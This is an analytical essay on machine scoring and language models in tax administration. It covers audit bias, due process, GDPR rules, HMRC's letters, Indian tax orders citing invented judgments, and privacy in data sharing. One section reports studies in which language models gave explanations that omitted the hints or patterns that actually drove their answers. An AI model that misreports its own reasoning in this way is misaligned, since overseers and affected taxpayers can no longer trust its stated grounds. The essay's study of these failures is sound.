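The IRS also blamed dishonest tax preparers, but the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) could not verify this. The IRS estimated that Black taxpayers made up 20% of all EITC claimants and 26% of those who used high-risk preparers. That difference looks much too small to explain a threefold gap in audits.

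The law firm Fox Rothschild's *IRS increased audits of high income individuals during FY2024* (2025) reports that the IRS planned nearly 2.5 times as many audits of people with incomes over $400,000 as the 2019–2023 average. Staff cuts since then make it doubtful that the increase will last.

### Fairness between rich and poor

In the random audits, returns at the top of the income scale were the most likely to contain errors and had the largest average error. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) found that whether a more accurate model chooses more high-income taxpayers depends on what the model predicts. Each model in the study chose 0.644% of returns, or about 1.1 million a year, and an audit counted as "no change" if the taxpayer had understated the tax by less than $200.

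| Model and aim | Tax found per year | No-change rate | Who is selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant analysis, likeliest errors | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | More people at higher incomes |
| Random forest, likeliest errors | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | Mostly lower-middle and middle incomes; nobody in the top fifth |
| Random forest, largest expected errors | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | Mainly higher incomes |

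The second model is the best at avoiding people who have done nothing wrong, but it finds the least money. Errors by people with modest incomes are easier to predict, so those people fill the top of its list, and an authority that judged its models only by the no-change rate would end up auditing the middle class. The third model finds more than three times as much tax and puts more of the burden on the rich, but it would also examine about 262,000 people a year with no significant error, compared with 39,000 for the second.

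The researchers also tried standard fairness techniques on the second model. Requiring it to catch errors at the same rate in every income group reduced the amount of tax found to $0.7 billion. Changing what the model predicted improved fairness more and brought in more money.

That result assumes a fixed number of audits. When the budget was fixed at $125 million instead, and audits were chosen for the best return per dollar, almost all of them went to people with lower incomes, whichever model made the predictions. Auditing someone in the top tenth by income could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind of audit.

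This seems to contradict *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025), which found that audits of richer people return more per dollar. But that study measured returns across whole income groups and included later effects on compliance, while Black and colleagues selected the most profitable individual cases and counted only examiners' time. Cheap mail audits of a few selected poor people can look worthwhile even if auditing the poor in general is not.

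### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration, which also pays childcare benefits, used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and not being one could raise the score. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but was not told why they had scored high.

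Tax officials also considered nationality when looking for organised fraud. In 2018 the tax authority still held records of the dual nationality of about 1.4 million people, although it no longer needed those records.

The scores were only part of the reason families suffered so badly. Many came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, not through the model. Officials also interpreted the law so strictly that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. For many families this came to tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they usually refused a normal repayment plan. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

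By an early estimate, the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents between 2005 and 2019. Some lost their homes or jobs. A parliamentary inquiry found in its December 2020 report, "Unprecedented Injustice", that the government had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also criticised parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned the next month.

The Dutch data protection authority had already found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. In 2022 the government admitted that there had been institutional racism at the tax authority. It offered victims at least €30,000 each, and in 2026 it still had a minister in charge of redress. (A separate Dutch risk system, SyRI, ended after a court ruled against it on privacy grounds.)

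Deleting nationality from the model would have removed the most obvious discrimination. But the American system had no field for race, and its results still differed greatly by race.

### Would checking everyone be fairer?

The racial gap in audits arose when the IRS was already scoring nearly every return, so checking every filing with a model would not necessarily remove it. If the model checked all filings equally thoroughly, everyone would get a first look, wherever they lived and however they earned their money. But staff can follow up only a small share of flags, so someone still has to decide whose errors to prioritize.

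Records are also less complete for some groups. Suppose a screening model wrongly flagged one in ten of the EITC returns with no Social Security number for the child's father. At the rates in the study, that mistake alone would affect 5.4% of Black claimants with children and 3.7% of others. An LLM could help by reading a school letter or a lease that shows where the child lives, if the authority asked for one before treating the missing number as suspicious. It could also read the partnership papers behind rich people's returns, which could make their errors easier to find.

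However, an LLM also processes names, dialect and imperfect English, which a score built on numbers does not use. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked them to judge hypothetical defendants. The models convicted speakers of African American English 69% of the time and speakers of standard American English 62% of the time. Training on human feedback had made the models less openly racist but had not removed this bias.

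Also in 2024, Amit Haim and colleagues asked GPT-4 for advice about people with different names, such as how much to offer a seller for a used bicycle. Names common among Black women got the worst results overall, but the differences largely disappeared when the prompt included a relevant figure, such as an estimate of the item's value.

Those models are old and neither study was about tax, but the second suggests that bias is more likely when a model assesses the credibility of an explanation, such as Daniel Reyes's account of the $6,000 from his sister, than when it compares two bank figures. An authority could test for this by changing only the name or the dialect in a file and checking whether the flag changes.

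Tools for spotting forged paperwork could have a similar problem. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors of AI-written text. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of essays by non-native English speakers, but very few by American schoolchildren.

People also differ in their ability to answer a letter. Black and colleagues cite a study of EITC mail audits in which up to 75% of audits went against the taxpayer because the mail was undeliverable or the reply was missing or insufficient. Elzayn and colleagues note that failing to respond is more common among Black taxpayers and doesn't necessarily mean the claim was wrong. If the authority records every unanswered letter as a confirmed error and trains its next model on the results, the model will learn to pick people who don't reply.

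## From a flag to a demand: notice, reasons and appeal

If a letter goes unanswered, the authority can often bill the recipient, and the missing reply can also mislead the next model. How much the authority has to show before billing depends on the procedure, which varies a good deal even within US income tax.

### From the first letter to the Tax Court

Suppose the IRS decided that the $6,000 from Daniel Reyes's sister was unreported income. It would first send a letter proposing more tax and normally give him 30 days to reply. If his explanation didn't persuade the examiner, he could usually go to the IRS's Independent Office of Appeals, which can settle for less if it thinks the IRS might lose in court.

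If he and the IRS still disagreed, or if he never answered, the IRS would have to send a notice of deficiency, a formal letter stating the tax it believes he owes. He would then have 90 days to petition the US Tax Court, or 150 if he was abroad. The IRS couldn't collect the money during that time, and if he petitioned, it would have to wait for the court's decision. If he missed the deadline, he would normally have to pay in full and then sue for a refund to have a judge consider the tax.

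The Tax Court decides the amount afresh, so the IRS couldn't win by showing that a model gave Reyes a high score. But since *Greenberg's Express v. Commissioner* (1974), the court's judges have generally refused to examine how the IRS reached the figure in its notice, so Reyes would probably never learn why his return was selected.

The taxpayer usually has the burden of proof. That is reasonable for deductions, since he has the receipts, but it is hard for him to prove that he did not earn something. Most federal appeals courts therefore expect the IRS to produce some evidence linking him to the alleged income. An unexplained bank deposit counts, so Reyes would need his sister's testimony or a record of the loan.

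A third-party report may not be enough to support a tax demand. Ramon Portillo, a painter in Texas, reported $10,800 from one contractor, while the contractor's form showed $35,305. The IRS adopted the contractor's figure without checking it, and in 1991 a federal appeals court called that arbitrary. Congress later passed a similar rule, which requires the IRS to produce other evidence if a taxpayer has cooperated and reasonably disputes a third-party report in court. An LLM's summary of the report shouldn't count as other evidence, because it adds no new information.

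Penalties have stricter rules. The IRS has to prove civil fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and a supervisor must approve most penalties in writing. However, the law exempts penalties "automatically calculated through electronic means" from this approval. In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court applied the exemption to a penalty that software had added without any employee's involvement. The exemption makes sense for a penalty that follows from simple arithmetic. It would make much less sense for a model's opinion that Reyes had been negligent, and it's unclear whether a court would apply the exemption in that case.

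### When the bill comes first

For some errors, the IRS can skip the notice of deficiency and use its "math error" authority to change the tax immediately and tell the taxpayer afterwards. *New Law Brings Transparency to "Math Error" Notices* (Wilson, 2026) describes this as a summary assessment.

The qualifying errors go well beyond arithmetic. They include missing schedules, deductions above a legal limit and wrong Social Security numbers. The IRS can also treat a claim for the Earned Income Tax Credit for a child as an error, and deny it, if a federal child support register lists the claimant as the parent the child doesn't live with.

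The taxpayer has 60 days to object. If she does, the IRS must cancel the change and start again with the ordinary procedure, even if she sends no evidence. If she doesn't, she loses the chance to go to the Tax Court before paying. A congressional committee found that taxpayers often lost this chance because they didn't know about the deadline, according to IBFD's *IRS Math Error Letters to Show Calculations and 60-Day Abatement Deadline* (2025). In 2021 the IRS left the deadline out of millions of notices about pandemic payments.

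The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025) puts the usual number of these notices at several million a year, though the IRS counted fewer than a million in fiscal 2025. The US Congress's *Public Law 119–39* (2025) now requires each notice to identify the line of the return, the section of the tax code and the type of error, and to show how the correction changes the other figures. The deadline must appear in bold 14-point type beside the taxpayer's address on the first page. The IRS may no longer send a list of errors the taxpayer might have made.

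The new rules apply to notices sent after November 25, 2026, so it is too early to know whether more people will object. (Wilson gives the date as December 1, but the law counts twelve months from its enactment on November 25, 2025.) The law also requires a trial of certified mail and a report to Congress on how many people respond and how much tax the IRS cancels. These figures would be useful to anyone planning to send letters based on a model's flags.

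An LLM could write a notice in the new format. But the IRS can use math error authority only for certain listed errors, and Reyes's $6,000 isn't on the list. The Treasury has asked Congress several times for a broader power to correct returns that conflict with government records. Errors in those records would then lead to bills. For example, the IRS's records of children's fathers are missing more often for Black claimants.

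### How much process a flag needs

The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without "due process of law". To decide what that requires, American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after an exchange of letters, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed, because he could have one afterwards. It weighed three factors:

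1. the private interest at stake,
2. the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would reduce it,
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Court didn't write a formula, but a rough version is that a safeguard is worth having if

(reduction in the chance of a wrongful action) × (harm from a wrongful action) > cost of the safeguard

The British child benefit pilot produced 4,183 matches, and a payroll check cleared 527 families before HMRC stopped their payments, preventing a wrongful suspension in about 12.6% of cases. If each wrongful suspension would have done £500 of harm (an invented figure), the check was worth about £63 per case, surely more than it costs to look at a payroll record.

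The first factor is small when the IRS sends Reyes a letter that asks one question, and he probably needs no further protection before the letter goes out. The factor is large when a parent is waiting for a refund of several thousand dollars.

The second factor depends on the kind of flag. The Court thought written procedures were adequate for Eldridge partly because his case relied on doctors' reports, unlike *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a welfare case in which officials often had to judge whether someone was telling the truth. A flag based on a mismatch between two bank figures is more like Eldridge's case, while one based on disbelieving Reyes's account of the $6,000 is more like *Goldberg*. The Court also looked at the risk of error across the general run of cases, so a model's measured error rate would matter. An authority that had never measured it would have trouble arguing that the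 risk was low.

On the third factor, the government starts with an advantage in tax cases. In *Phillips v. Commissioner* (1931), the Supreme Court let it collect tax before a hearing as long as the taxpayer could get adequate review later. LLMs might weaken this advantage. If a model can read 100,000 replies as cheaply as it produced the flags, the government can't so easily argue that letting people reply first would cost too much.

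### When a score becomes a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, including decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Germany uses this exception to let its tax offices issue assessments entirely by computer when nothing about the return calls for an official's attention. Only individuals have this right, so Reyes would have it in Europe but a company wouldn't.

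In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank using it "draws strongly" on it (case C-634/21). A German bank had refused a loan to someone with a low score from the credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. If the Court had accepted this, the applicant might have got an explanation from nobody, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan. An authority might make a similar argument if its model produces a score and an official makes the decision.

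The Court has not ruled on a tax authority's flags, but its reasoning suggests roughly the following.

| What the authority does with the score | Is it an automated decision under Article 22? |
|---|---|
| An official reads the file and often disagrees with the score | Probably not |
| The computer sends a letter with one question | Probably not, because the effect is small |
| An official confirms nearly every high score, which stops a payment | Probably yes |
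| The computer changes the tax and sends a bill | Yes, so national law has to authorise it |

The difference between the first and third rows is how often the official disagrees, which an authority can count.

If the score is a decision, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found her credit too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually used to get from her data to the result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

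A tax office could write to someone like Reyes, "We could not match €6,000 of your deposits to a sale, a loan or a refund. If the difference had been under €1,000, we would not have contacted you." This notice is short, and he could act on it. The tax office might object to revealing the €1,000 threshold, and the GDPR lets national law limit these rights to protect taxation, to the extent that is necessary and proportionate.

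EU law also gives taxpayers some access to the evidence in value added tax and customs cases. In *Glencore* (C-189/18), the Hungarian tax authority had denied a grain trader a deduction because of findings from proceedings against its suppliers. Glencore had not taken part in those proceedings and saw only part of the evidence. The Court ruled in 2019 that the authority could use such findings but had to give Glencore a chance to see the material behind them, including anything that might help its defence, unless a public interest justified withholding it. A model that links thousands of firms would often flag one because of another's records, so this situation could become common. If an official relied on a model's note about a supplier, the buyer would have a strong case for seeing both the note and the invoices it was based on.

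### The dispute over HMRC's letters

Taxpayers may also not know that an authority is using a language model. Thomas Elsbury runs a business that helps companies claim Britain's tax relief for research and development (R&D). Some of his contacts had received letters from HMRC that contained American spellings and long dashes, and sounded convincing but didn't fit the facts of the claim. In December 2023 he asked HMRC under the Freedom of Information Act whether its R&D compliance team used LLMs and, if so, with what safeguards.

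HMRC replied in January 2024 that it had the information but would not release it, because doing so could harm tax collection. It upheld that decision in May, after an internal review that Elsbury had requested in February. In September it told the Information Commissioner, the regulator, that its answer had been wrong and that it should have refused to say whether it had any information. The Commissioner accepted this in November, reasoning that uncertainty about HMRC's methods deters fraud.

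Elsbury appealed to the First-tier Tribunal and won. In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the panel called HMRC's change of position untenable. It found that HMRC had offered no evidence that an answer would help fraudsters, and it accepted that suspicion about AI was putting honest companies off claiming. Elsbury said that HMRC now challenged about 20% of claims, up from between 2% and 5%, and that some small firms were repaying £5,000 to £10,000 of relief to avoid the correspondence.

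The tribunal found that the letters "indicated" the use of AI, but this finding carries limited weight because the Commissioner didn't attend the hearing, so nobody challenged Elsbury's evidence, and many people use long dashes. The panel did not decide whether AI had rejected any claim. Craggs (2025), in *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*, describes the order as requiring HMRC to reveal this. The order only required HMRC to state whether it held the information, and then either supply it or give its grounds for refusing.

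HMRC eventually said that the team did not use generative AI on R&D claims and that HMRC had not approved it for writing to taxpayers. *HMRC's plans for AI* (Cattell, 2025) cites a Financial Times report of this answer. The report also mentioned suggestions that individual caseworkers had used AI without permission. If they did, the problem would be harder to fix than one in an official system, because HMRC would have no record of which letters were affected.

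HMRC has since introduced such tools openly. In March 2026 it told advisers that all staff who had completed its AI training, including R&D caseworkers, could use Microsoft's Copilot, according to its *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes* (2026). It was also testing a tool that summarises R&D claims, so far only on cases it had already finished checking. At the same meeting, an adviser asked why HMRC's letters still began with questions that the claim form had clearly answered. HMRC replied that this was not the service it expected from caseworkers. Horton (2026) reports in *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences* that by April HMRC had rolled out that many licences and was about to switch on AI agents.

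### Tax orders that cited invented judgments

In India, courts have found invented case law in tax orders. In an early case, decided in December 2024, the Bengaluru bench of the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal relied on four judgments to rule on Buckeye Trust. Two were invented, one combined an invented name with another case's citation, and the fourth was real but irrelevant, according to SpicyIP's *Phantom Precedents* (2025). The tribunal later withdrew its order.

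In March 2025, a tax officer raised KMG Wires' declared income from 30.9 million rupees to 279.1 million. About nine-tenths of the increase came from loans by the company's directors. The officer had included the balance carried over from earlier years, and justified this by citing three judgments that did not exist. The Bombay High Court cancelled the assessment that October, in an order given in TaxHeal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025). The judges warned officials not to trust AI results blindly, but nobody established where the citations had come from.

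The officer also made an older kind of mistake. He rejected 21.6 million rupees of purchases on the grounds that the supplier hadn't answered a letter, but the supplier had sent about 100 pages of invoices and transport records nearly three weeks before the order. The letter, dated March 4, had asked for a reply by March 5. The tax department argued that its inspectors had found no working factory at the supplier's address. That may have been a good reason for doubt, but the officer still had to consider the reply. An LLM that read incoming mail could have prevented this mistake. The court ordered a fresh decision, with a hearing and at least seven days' notice of any judgments the officer planned to cite.

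More cases followed in 2026. In February the Gujarat High Court considered an order against Marhabba Overseas in which a tax commissioner appeared to have used AI-generated citations without reading the judgments, TaxGuru reports. Officials in Amritsar sent a company a notice that still contained an AI tool's suggestions for improving the draft, and the Punjab and Haryana High Court set the notice aside, according to Bar & Bench's *P&H High Court sets aside GST notice which contained AI suggestions*.

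In another Gujarat case, a probationary officer admitted using AI to draft an order while handling the cancellation of Faiz Enterprise's goods and services tax registration. *Gujarat HC Quashes GST Orders Over AI-Cited Non-Existent Judgments* (Kanoi, 2026) reports that one cited judgment did not exist and two others had the wrong citations and did not apply. The firm's internal appeal failed in May (Taxo.online, *GST Cancellation Order Based on AI-Generated Non-Existent Case Laws Set Aside*, 2026), and the High Court didn't intervene until August 20, eight months after the cancellation. By then the state had told its officers to check every AI-suggested source against the official text and to quote the original paragraph instead of paraphrasing it. The court made any breach of these instructions contempt, according to Bar & Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in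 tax orders* (2026).

The largest case reached the Supreme Court of India. A customs official in Surat had fined Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya 4.25 billion rupees, very roughly $45 million, for declaring natural diamonds as laboratory-grown. The Gujarat High Court upheld the penalty in January 2026. In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India and Another* (2026), the Supreme Court judges looked up the citations themselves and found that some were fake and some were real judgments that did not support the point. On September 2 they cancelled the penalty and the High Court's order, and sent the case to a different official.

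They applied a rule from that July, under which a decision that relies on even an "iota" of invented material is no decision at all. The rule gives officials a strong reason to check citations, which takes a few minutes each. But the rule is also crude. The Supreme Court never considered whether Gadiya's diamonds were natural, so the government may have lost a year on a sound penalty because of some bad citations. Under a narrower rule, courts would ask whether the order could stand without the invented material. That would save more good orders but also tempt officials to add doubtful authorities and see whether anyone noticed.

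### Whether a human reviewer catches the error

The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", an official who must approve what the model proposes. HMRC promises that AI will not replace human decisions, and Gujarat's instructions contain the same principle. But officials were responsible for all the Indian orders, and reviewers missed the faults in two of the largest disputes. How well an official's approval protects people depends on how often that official would spot a mistake.

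In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 45%, so expertise helped, but not enough to make their review dependable. A 2012 review of medical studies by Kate Goddard and colleagues found a smaller effect overall, with wrong computer advice raising the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

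People don't always defer to algorithms, though. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff who screened child welfare calls in Pennsylvania while a technical fault was producing some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the scores with other information they had about the families. In Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert.

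The evidence from border and tax checks is also mixed. European officials reject most of the automated hits on air passengers, and tax inspectors in Senegal tended to skip the audits an algorithm had chosen. But in Michigan, the agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that investigators had handled. Officials seem to get better results when they have separate information and are free to disagree. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary cannot check it and has no reason to doubt it.

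The summary may even make the review worse. In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), people were more likely to accept an AI system's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. An authority could test its reviewers by adding deliberately wrong flags to their queue. If the reviewers approved most of them, the authority would have little basis for treating their approval as a separate decision, and under the SCHUFA ruling a court might not treat it as one either.

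### Why the stated reason may not be the real one

An LLM generates its explanation for a flag one token at a time, like the rest of its text, and training rewards explanations that people find convincing. No part of the model looks up what caused the flag and reports it. A model that reasons before it answers can base its explanation on that reasoning, but features of the file that the reasoning doesn't mention may still affect the result.

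Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and one model's average accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion, and gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to questions given to reasoning models. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

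Another Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, which is a valid way to add but not the method it had used. These are old models, and newer ones may be better, but their makers still train them mostly on whether their answers look right.

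How much this matters depends on how the authority uses the reason. Suppose a model flags the electrician's return with the explanation that two repairs claimed for the van were to a family car. If an official confirms this from the receipts, the deduction is wrong, whatever caused the flag. The official can include the receipts in the letter, and the Tax Court can judge them.

But a reason can be true without being why the model flagged her. Perhaps a thousand other electricians also deducted a family car, and the model chose her because her emails were in imperfect English. Checking the receipts wouldn't reveal this, but running the file again with the English corrected might. The authority could also run the file without the two receipts. If the model still flagged her, the receipts couldn't have been the whole reason. Such tests come closer than the model's own explanation to what the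 Court required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because they show how different data would have changed the result.

The authority would have to run each version several times to rule out chance differences. Changing one fact may also make the file inconsistent, for example if the receipts for repairs are removed but the bank payment for them stays in the records.

### Whether the selection rules should stay secret

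Officials have good reason to hide exactly how they select cases. Spain's tax agency gives closer attention to companies with revenue above €6 million, and Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found unusually many companies reporting revenue just below that amount. If the IRS announced that it ignored unexplained deposits under $1,000, some traders would presumably split their cash into deposits of $900.

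US law lets the IRS withhold its selection standards if disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. Congress added this protection in 1981, after an appeals court sided with a couple who wanted the audit data behind the scoring formula. Germany forbids publishing details of its tax risk systems if that could endanger fair and lawful taxation, but it also requires random selection and regular reviews of the systems.

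Secrecy does less harm to a person who only wants to dispute a bill than to one who wants to challenge the model. Reyes can explain the $6,000 without knowing the threshold or the score, as long as the letter identifies the payment. He would need much more information to show that the model treats transfers between immigrants' relatives as sales, because his own file would not reveal the pattern. Secrecy also hides mistakes that could be disclosed without helping fraudsters. Robodebt's averaging method was wrong, and explaining it would hardly have helped anyone commit fraud.

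The arguments for secrecy and for disclosure concern different information. An evader would benefit most from thresholds, weights and unlimited access to the model, while a court looking for a systematic error would start with the records used, the faults the model looks for, its error rates and how often officials overrule it. An authority could publish the second group and show the first only to a judge or independent inspector. The two groups won't always be easy to separate, since a list of the records used also reveals which ones the authority doesn't have. But HMRC went much too far in refusing even to confirm that it held information about LLMs, and the tribunal found no evidence that an answer would help fraudsters.

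## Privacy when the state combines what it already holds

Most of the records an authority's model reads would look harmless on their own. An electrician's file might contain her mileage log, her bank statements and a form about her health insurance. Together, they could show that she drives to the same town every Thursday, pays a clinic there, has hired a divorce lawyer and has just taken her husband off her insurance. She may have told nobody that she is ill or that her marriage is ending, but an authority that used the model to check her mileage would have evidence of both.

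The authority may hold each of these records lawfully, but combining and reading them is a new intrusion. Many privacy rules barely cover that step because no government could previously afford to do it for everyone.

### Practical obscurity

American lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the privacy people have when public records about them are inconvenient to find. The phrase is from *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS journalist had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI kept such records on more than 24 million people, and most of the arrests and convictions in them were already public somewhere.

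The Supreme Court ruled for the FBI. In theory, anyone could have assembled the same facts by visiting courthouses and police stations across the country. Few people would have done so, and the Court thought the difficulty of gathering the records gave people privacy.

The ruling was about what the FBI had to release to the public, so it doesn't stop the government from reading its own files. But the same difficulty has also protected people from officials. The earlier cost estimate assumed 15,000 words for an ordinary return, which would take a person an hour to read at 250 words a minute. At that rate, reading 160 million returns would take nearly 90,000 people a full year. A small language model could read them all for about $3.2 million. No legislature enacted this protection, so an authority can remove it without changing any law.

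Using language models to read records also weakens some of the rules that legislatures did enact. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains how this could happen with intelligence data. Some US rules restrict searches for a particular American's name or email address, and each search leaves a record. A language model can search by meaning. If an analyst asked it who was organising a protest, it could, without anyone having typed the person's name, identify someone whose messages never used the word "protest".

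The article's argument is about spy agencies and it doesn't report any measured cases, but the argument also applies to tax. An IRS employee who looks up a neighbour's return without a work reason commits a crime, and the lookup leaves a trace. An employee who asked a model for traders who give money to a mosque would get a list of names without looking up any individual's return.

### Why the Constitution protects bank records so little

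The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but it gives little protection to records that somebody else holds. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey business used subpoenas to get Mitch Miller's records from his banks, which didn't tell him. The Supreme Court held that he had no constitutionally protected expectation of privacy in the records, because they belonged to the banks and he had taken the risk that the banks would pass on what he told them.

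Congress has added some protection. If the IRS summons a named taxpayer's records from a bank, it normally has to tell the taxpayer, who can ask a court to block the summons. If it doesn't know the names, it needs a judge's approval for a "John Doe" summons, and must show that the request concerns an identifiable group, that it has a reasonable basis for suspecting its members, and that it can't readily get the information elsewhere. A request for the records of everyone who is self-employed would probably fail that test. But Congress could bypass the test by requiring banks to report deposits routinely, as they already report interest.

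*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the reasoning in *Miller*. The FBI had obtained nearly 13,000 location points from phone companies, covering 127 days of robbery suspect Timothy Carpenter's movements. The Court held that the FBI needed a warrant, citing how much the records revealed, how many people they covered and how hard it is to avoid creating them. It called its decision narrow and left *Miller* in place.

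James Harper tried to extend *Carpenter* to financial records. In 2016 the IRS sought three years of records on all US customers of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Only 800 to 900 people a year had been reporting bitcoin gains on the relevant form, so the IRS had reason to suspect underreporting. It later limited the request to accounts with at least $20,000 of one type of transaction in a year, and a judge reduced the kinds of records it could obtain. Coinbase handed over data on about 14,000 customers. Harper, who received a warning letter from the IRS in 2019, argued that the agency had searched his records unconstitutionally.

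A federal appeals court rejected this in September 2024. It held that *Miller* governed because Coinbase's records were much like a bank's and revealed far less than a phone's movements. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, by then called *Harper v. O'Donnell*, in June 2025, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. Harper's case concerned one company's records. A system that joined bank, phone and travel data would look more like *Carpenter*, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether combining records can amount to a search when obtaining each of them does not.

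### The tax secrecy rule

The strongest American protection is section 6103 of the tax code, which makes tax returns and related information confidential unless a listed exception applies. Congress wrote it in 1976, after President Nixon's staff had tried to use tax files against his opponents. An official who wilfully breaks it can go to prison for up to five years, and a victim can claim at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure.

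Section 6103 mainly restricts the disclosure of tax information outside the IRS. Employees and contractors may use returns when their work on tax administration requires it. Using an LLM to check every return for unpaid tax would therefore probably be lawful, even if a private company supplied the model.

The exceptions that give outsiders access to tax data are also extensive. TIGTA's *The IRS Cannot Readily Identify All Federal Tax Information Data-Sharing Agreements* (2026) counted 1,124 agreements, most of which help state and local governments collect their own taxes. The IRS's privacy office knew of 1,094, and TIGTA found the other 30 through its own inquiries. In addition, 27 contracts gave private firms access to tax information for work such as scanning. The IRS had no central list of who receives its data, but has agreed to create one.

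Even the number of disclosures is doubtful. TIGTA cites official reports of more than 35 billion disclosures in 2024 and 18.2 million in 2025. A real fall of 99.9% seems very unlikely, so one figure may be in the wrong units.

Congress exempted matches made for tax administration from the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, whose safeguards would have been useful here. Under the Act, a federal agency that matches records to check benefit claims needs a written agreement and an internal board's approval. Before it cuts someone's benefits, it generally has to verify the match independently and give the person a chance to contest it. Robodebt lacked these steps. Because of the exemption, a false match involving Reyes would get only the protection of ordinary tax procedure.

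### Sharing addresses with immigration enforcement

In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, which directs agency heads to open their unclassified records to officials the President chooses and to withdraw internal rules that obstruct sharing. The order applies only as far as the law allows, so it could not repeal section 6103.

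The next month the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed that ICE could request taxpayers' addresses from the IRS. Several IRS officials resigned over this, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026). The agreement relied on an exception for investigating crimes unrelated to tax, such as staying in the country after a final removal order. To use the exception, an agency has to supply the taxpayer's name and address and explain why the information matters to the investigation. The people who receive the information must be personally and directly engaged in that investigation.

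In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against immigrant groups that wanted to stop the IRS from sharing addresses with ICE. Notice & Comment's *D. C. Circuit Review* reports that the court found the law clearly allows the IRS to disclose an address in response to a valid request. On September 8 the same court upheld an order blocking the sharing, because the IRS had not made sure that ICE's requests were valid. The two rulings appear consistent, and Judge Patricia Millett joined both opinions.

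The IRS had matched a name and taxpayer number for most of the addresses it released. But its software had barely checked the address that ICE supplied, so it accepted entries such as "Unknown Address".

Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026) uses the trial judge's count of violations in its headline. That count is 90% of the 47,289 disclosures, while the IRS admitted to "less than 5%". The IRS counted addresses that looked incomplete, but the judge also included requests whose address might have been valid.

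ICE also listed the same employee as the contact for all 1.28 million requests, according to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus's *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026). The caucus is a partisan source because it filed a brief against the policy. If the detail is right, it is hard to believe that this employee was directly engaged in 1.28 million criminal investigations.

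Raymond (2026), in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, quotes the appeals court's objection that the IRS had automated the process "without any individual review or any other means of ensuring compliance". The words after "or" suggest that the IRS might be allowed to automate disclosures if software such as an LLM checked each legal condition, which would mean comparing the addresses and reading the stated reasons.

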